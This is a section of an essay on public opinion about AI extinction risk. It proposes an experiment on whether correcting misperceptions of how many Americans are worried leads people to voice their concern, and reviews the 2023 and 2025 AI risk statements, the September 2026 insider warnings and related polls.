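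In other respects the AI case is closer to the weak climate results. The Saudi men already had a decision to make about their wives' work, but many people who worry about AI rarely think about it. Americans' views on AI catastrophe are also far less uniform than the Saudi men's views on women working. If 73% are concerned, about one listener in four is not, and a worried person can't tell from the figure which of her friends are unconcerned. Judging by the 11-country study, which is probably the best guide, a national statistic alone would increase willingness to speak very little, if at all. Telling her what the people in the room think should have a larger effect.

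Corrections should have less effect on acts that take more money or effort, and some corrections could reduce action. A person who learns that most of the country shares her worry may conclude that her donation or letter to a senator is unnecessary. The effect also depends on which figure people are told. If Americans overestimate how many people think extinction is likely, then telling them that 27% do would lower their estimates, and the carbon tax experiment suggests that some would do less as a result.

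### A trial for AI

A trial should measure actual speech, because people who say they would talk may not do so. The simplest way is to include a conversation in the experiment. Researchers could first survey a national sample about many subjects, including whether people are concerned that AI could threaten human survival and how many others they think share that concern. A week later, each concerned person would have a ten-minute text chat with a stranger about what life will be like in 2040. The researchers would record whether the concerned person brought up the danger to humanity before the stranger did.

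All the partners would be people who had also said they were concerned, and they would receive no special information. The participants would differ only in what they read just before the chat:

1. Nothing about AI.
2. That a pollster had asked Americans about AI and human survival, without the result.
3. The same, with the result that 73% were concerned.
4. The same as the second group, plus the fact that their partner is concerned.

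The second group is essential because any message about a poll on AI also reminds people of AI. Without this group, researchers could mistake the effect of the reminder for the effect of the correction. The fourth group shows the most that a correction could achieve, since its members know that their listener agrees with them. If even they seldom raised the subject, most worried people must be staying quiet for some reason other than a mistaken belief about others.

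After the chat, participants would estimate again how many Americans are concerned and say how worried they themselves are. They would also choose whether to give a small sum to an organisation that works on AI risk. Four weeks later, the researchers would repeat these questions and ask how many conversations about AI and human survival each person had started since.

| Result | Likely explanation |
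|---|---|
| Group 2 speaks more than group 1, and group 3 no more than group 2 | The reminder mattered and the figure did not |
| Group 3 speaks more than group 2 and is no more worried | Liberation or efficacy |
| Group 3 speaks more than group 2 and is also more worried | At least partly corroboration |
| Only group 4 speaks more than group 2 | People need to know about their listener, and a national figure is too remote |
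| Group 3 raises its estimates but gives less money than group 2 | Free-riding |

The researchers could separate liberation from efficacy by telling some participants that their partner would see their name and others that the chat was anonymous. If liberation explains the effect, the effect should be larger among participants whose names are visible, because embarrassment should matter more to them.

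If 20% of the second group raised the subject, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase to 25% in the third. The four groups would need 4,400 participants and as many partners. If 73% of adults are concerned, the researchers would have to survey about 12,000 people to find these 8,800. If 72% of participants came back after four weeks, as in the German study, the follow-up could detect a difference of about 6 points. The experiment would be too small to detect an effect as small as the one in the 11-country study, which would take more than 6,000 people in each group.

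The main comparison should include everyone in each group, whether or not they believed the figure. Researchers should also report results separately for people who had guessed too low and people who had guessed too high. If the correction works by changing estimates, it should encourage people who guessed too low to speak and act, and discourage those who guessed too high.

Druckman's result suggests a second experiment, in which some participants also read an objection to the poll. A critic could accurately point out that only 27% of voters call extinction likely and only 6% name AI as one of their top two issues. Anyone who publicises the 73% should expect this objection, so an effect that disappears when people read it would be of little use outside the laboratory.

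## Public statements and polls meant to show how many are worried about AI

Since 2023, campaigners have collected signatures from experts and celebrities, commissioned polls and urged one another to speak more bluntly. Some say they want to make concern about AI common knowledge, so their efforts are the closest thing so far to a nationwide attempt to correct people's beliefs about how many others worry. But these efforts had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell what they changed.

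### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In the introduction, the organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make this easier. They also wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously.

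The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said the statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future.

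One poll isn't enough to tell whether concern grew, and in later polls the share of Americans concerned that AI will end the human race fell, to 36% by late 2024. The statement's organisers wanted to make existing worry easier to voice, so this decline doesn't mean the statement failed. Nobody seems to have measured whether people voiced their worry more.

The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement's introduction also mentions common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence".

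The institute recruited signatories from both sides of American politics. According to its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), they included the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. Five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders also signed. The online copy of the release carries a later date than the launch.

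Both introductions refer to experts and public figures, so readers learn that Nobel laureates are worried but learn nothing about their own neighbours. The number of signatures, which the Future of Life Institute has reported as 134,015 for the 2025 statement, doesn't help them much either. Even if every signatory were an American adult, that would be only about one American adult in 2,000, so anyone who treated the count as a measure of support would conclude that almost nobody agreed.

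In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz explained why he had signed the statement. He took it to mean that nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of bringing about superintelligence under present conditions. He thought it important to create common knowledge of this, "which we very clearly do not yet have".

Some later events went the way the signatories wanted. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed a ban on superintelligent models. But AI had become much more capable by then, so it is unclear how much the statements contributed to these events.

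### How a public statement differs from a private correction

In most experiments on corrections, people read the true figure in private, so they learned what others thought but not whether others had also seen the figure. People can learn both from a public announcement.

Suppose 73 of the 100 people in an office are worried about AI catastrophe, but each will say so only if she knows most of her colleagues are worried too. One of them receives a letter with the true figure. She now knows most of the office agrees with her, but nobody will back her if she speaks up, because nobody else has seen the letter.

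Sending the same letter to all 100 people may not help. All 73 worried people would now back anyone who spoke, but each thinks she is the only one who got a letter, so she expects the others to stay silent and says nothing herself. If the director reads the figure aloud at a staff meeting, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. A worried person can then expect about three in four colleagues to back her.

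Most publicity falls somewhere between the letters and the meeting. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. A worried person could therefore reasonably assume that most people she meets have heard about the warnings, but she has less reason to assume that they know how many Americans are worried.

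The classroom experiment by Geiger and Swim comes closest to testing a public correction, because all the students in a session saw the same graph of their class's opinions. But no students saw the graph alone, so we can't tell how much seeing it together mattered.

### Soares's case for speaking plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people worried about AI should say what they believe "loudly and often", because listeners take their cue from the speaker. In his view, listeners are more likely to treat the worry as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as serious and widely shared.

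He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years. If the guests had been holding back to avoid seeming extreme, they had misjudged how worried the official already was.

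Most of Soares's evidence comes from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also mostly responded well. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and most of the people they asked who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had agreed to endorse it publicly.

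Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. The private praise from Congress is the most relevant to pluralistic ignorance because it suggests that some politicians hide their concern. But the praise could also be politeness, and Soares reports being told that officials probably just say what their supporters want to hear. Endorsements from prominent people also don't show how an accountant's colleagues would react if she brought up human extinction at lunch.

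Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid for politicians to see what it was about. He admits that the evidence didn't settle the disagreement. The drafter was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

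One commenter on the post agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but added that they can confidently state a moderate position, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it. Another warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker is "very confused about how many people agree". Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to pretend something was obvious to them when it wasn't.

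One commenter argued that most people already have serious concerns about AI, but need to know they are the majority before they can put moral pressure on AI developers. Another cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement and 12% disagreed, and was confused that the same view could seem to be held by both a tiny minority and a majority. He still opposed stigmatising developers, because people look to leading AI scientists, and even company heads, to judge whether the risk is serious.

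Polls support the claim that many people are concerned, but they don't show that people are unaware of this, which the argument also requires. The two proposals could be tested separately. If Soares is right, a confident speaker should get a better response than an embarrassed one, even from listeners who have never seen a poll. If the commenter is right, publicising the figure should help even when the speaker is timid.

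### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". If so, the public had been hearing a milder view than these insiders held.

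Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days. Earlier warnings had far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. These counts don't show how many people are worried, because one person can view a post more than once and people who read a warning may disagree with it.

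More prominent people spoke up after Coxon's post. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. But prominent people had already been speaking publicly before Coxon did. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before Coxon's post that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI.

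It is also hard to say whether those who spoke had been hiding their concern. Soares had described Cruz as somewhat dismissive in asking Elon Musk about killer robots in January 2025. Cruz may have changed his mind by September 2026, or he may have felt freer to say what he already thought, and his public remarks fit both explanations.

### What the polls showed before and after

If more people talk about their worry after public warnings about AI, anonymous polls could help show whether they had been hiding it or the warnings changed their minds. Their anonymous answers would stay the same if they had been hiding it, but would change if the warnings had persuaded them.

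No pollster appears to have asked the same question about human survival shortly before and shortly after 8 September. The closest comparisons are about AI in general:

| What people said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
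| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov), or moving too fast (Associated Press) | 63% in July | 64% in autumn |

None of these changes is large. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between them is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. The last row compares results from two pollsters who worded their questions differently.

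Opinion had also been getting more negative before September. In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, according to Semafor. Even a clear rise in September might therefore have been part of an older trend.

At least one poll had found a majority worried about human survival long before Coxon's post. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is about twice the share of voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll the following summer, and the gap is another reason to be careful with any single figure.

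Prominent people spoke out more, while general attitudes to AI hardly changed. This fits people voicing concern they had hidden better than it fits a broad change of opinion, although fear for human survival could have risen without affecting answers about AI in general. It fits equally well with news coverage leading people who had rarely thought about extinction to talk about it more. Asking people before and after the warnings how many others they thought were worried would have helped to separate these explanations.

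Lichtenberg suggests that the post spread so widely because growing opposition to data centres in early 2026 had already made the public suspicious of the industry. He also describes an "availability cascade", an idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Repetition can also make a view seem more common than it is, so some Americans may have gone from underestimating worry about AI to overestimating it.

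### Objections to publicising a majority

Headlines about a majority can make mild opinions sound strong. In reporting on Politico's September poll, The Express Tribune accurately wrote that a majority of Americans "see risk", but Common Dreams wrote "fear" and Landymore wrote "terrified".

Campaigners can reply that mild concern is enough for some purposes. For example, listeners who are somewhat concerned probably won't laugh at a woman who mentions her worry at dinner. Mild concern matters less in an election, where few voters rank AI among their top two issues.

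Publicity could also make people associate the worry with one party, which would discourage the other party's supporters from voicing it. Liberals are already more worried than conservatives, but the issue isn't clearly associated with either party yet. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of Americans agree with neither party on AI policy. In July, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Organisers can lower the risk by recruiting from both sides, as the Future of Life Institute did.

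An experiment on political messages about AI gives another reason for caution. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about how automation and AI would affect the economy, and the rest read none. Everyone could then support one of three petitions on Change.org.

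The pessimistic statement raised support for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. But people who read an optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign any petition, so political messages can change what people want without making them more willing to act.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but their finding is only weak evidence against publicising worry about catastrophe. The statements in their study were about jobs and the economy, and didn't come from a real party or politician. A warning about extinction would also be closer to the pessimistic statement than to the two statements they link to the 3-point fall.

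In the experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Advocates also pay for some of the polls they cite. The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the 2025 statement. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, then said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including anyone who was unsure, as an opponent of a race. The 64% is a better measure of support for the institute's position.

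A poll funded by advocates can still be sound, and the institute published its full results so others could check them. Independent polls also find that Americans favour caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Campaigners should cite independent polls where possible, because sceptics have less reason to dismiss them.

Finally, the number of people who worry about a risk doesn't show how large the risk is. Campaigners can reply that they cite the number to show worried people that others share their concern, which is a claim about public opinion, not AI. But some people will treat it as evidence about AI. Climate change sceptics seem to have made a similar inference about climate change when they learned what other Americans thought.

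Experts' views are better evidence of the risk than the public's, although Axios reported that some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. Many people may be worried because they heard the experts, in which case citing the two groups as separate reasons to believe in the risk would count some of the same evidence twice.

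### What an accurate message would say

An accurate message names the poll, its date and what people were asked. For example:

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

At least four poll results share the figure 73%, so it is ambiguous without the question's wording. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 73% put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries. In YouGov's July poll, 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. The Future of Life Institute found that 73% supported robust regulation.

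The message should not claim that 73% of Americans expect AI to end humanity or want to ban superintelligence. If it is about how likely people think extinction is, it should instead cite the 27% of voters who called it likely in May and June. Giving both figures would make the message longer and perhaps less striking, but harder to attack.

Someone who wants people in a workplace or club to talk about their worries about AI could ask them Quinnipiac's question anonymously and show the whole group the result at once. Members would learn how many of the people they actually talk to are worried, and each would know that the others had seen the same figure. In a small group, the result might show that only one or two people are worried, which could make those people less willing to speak. She should decide before asking that she will show the result either way.
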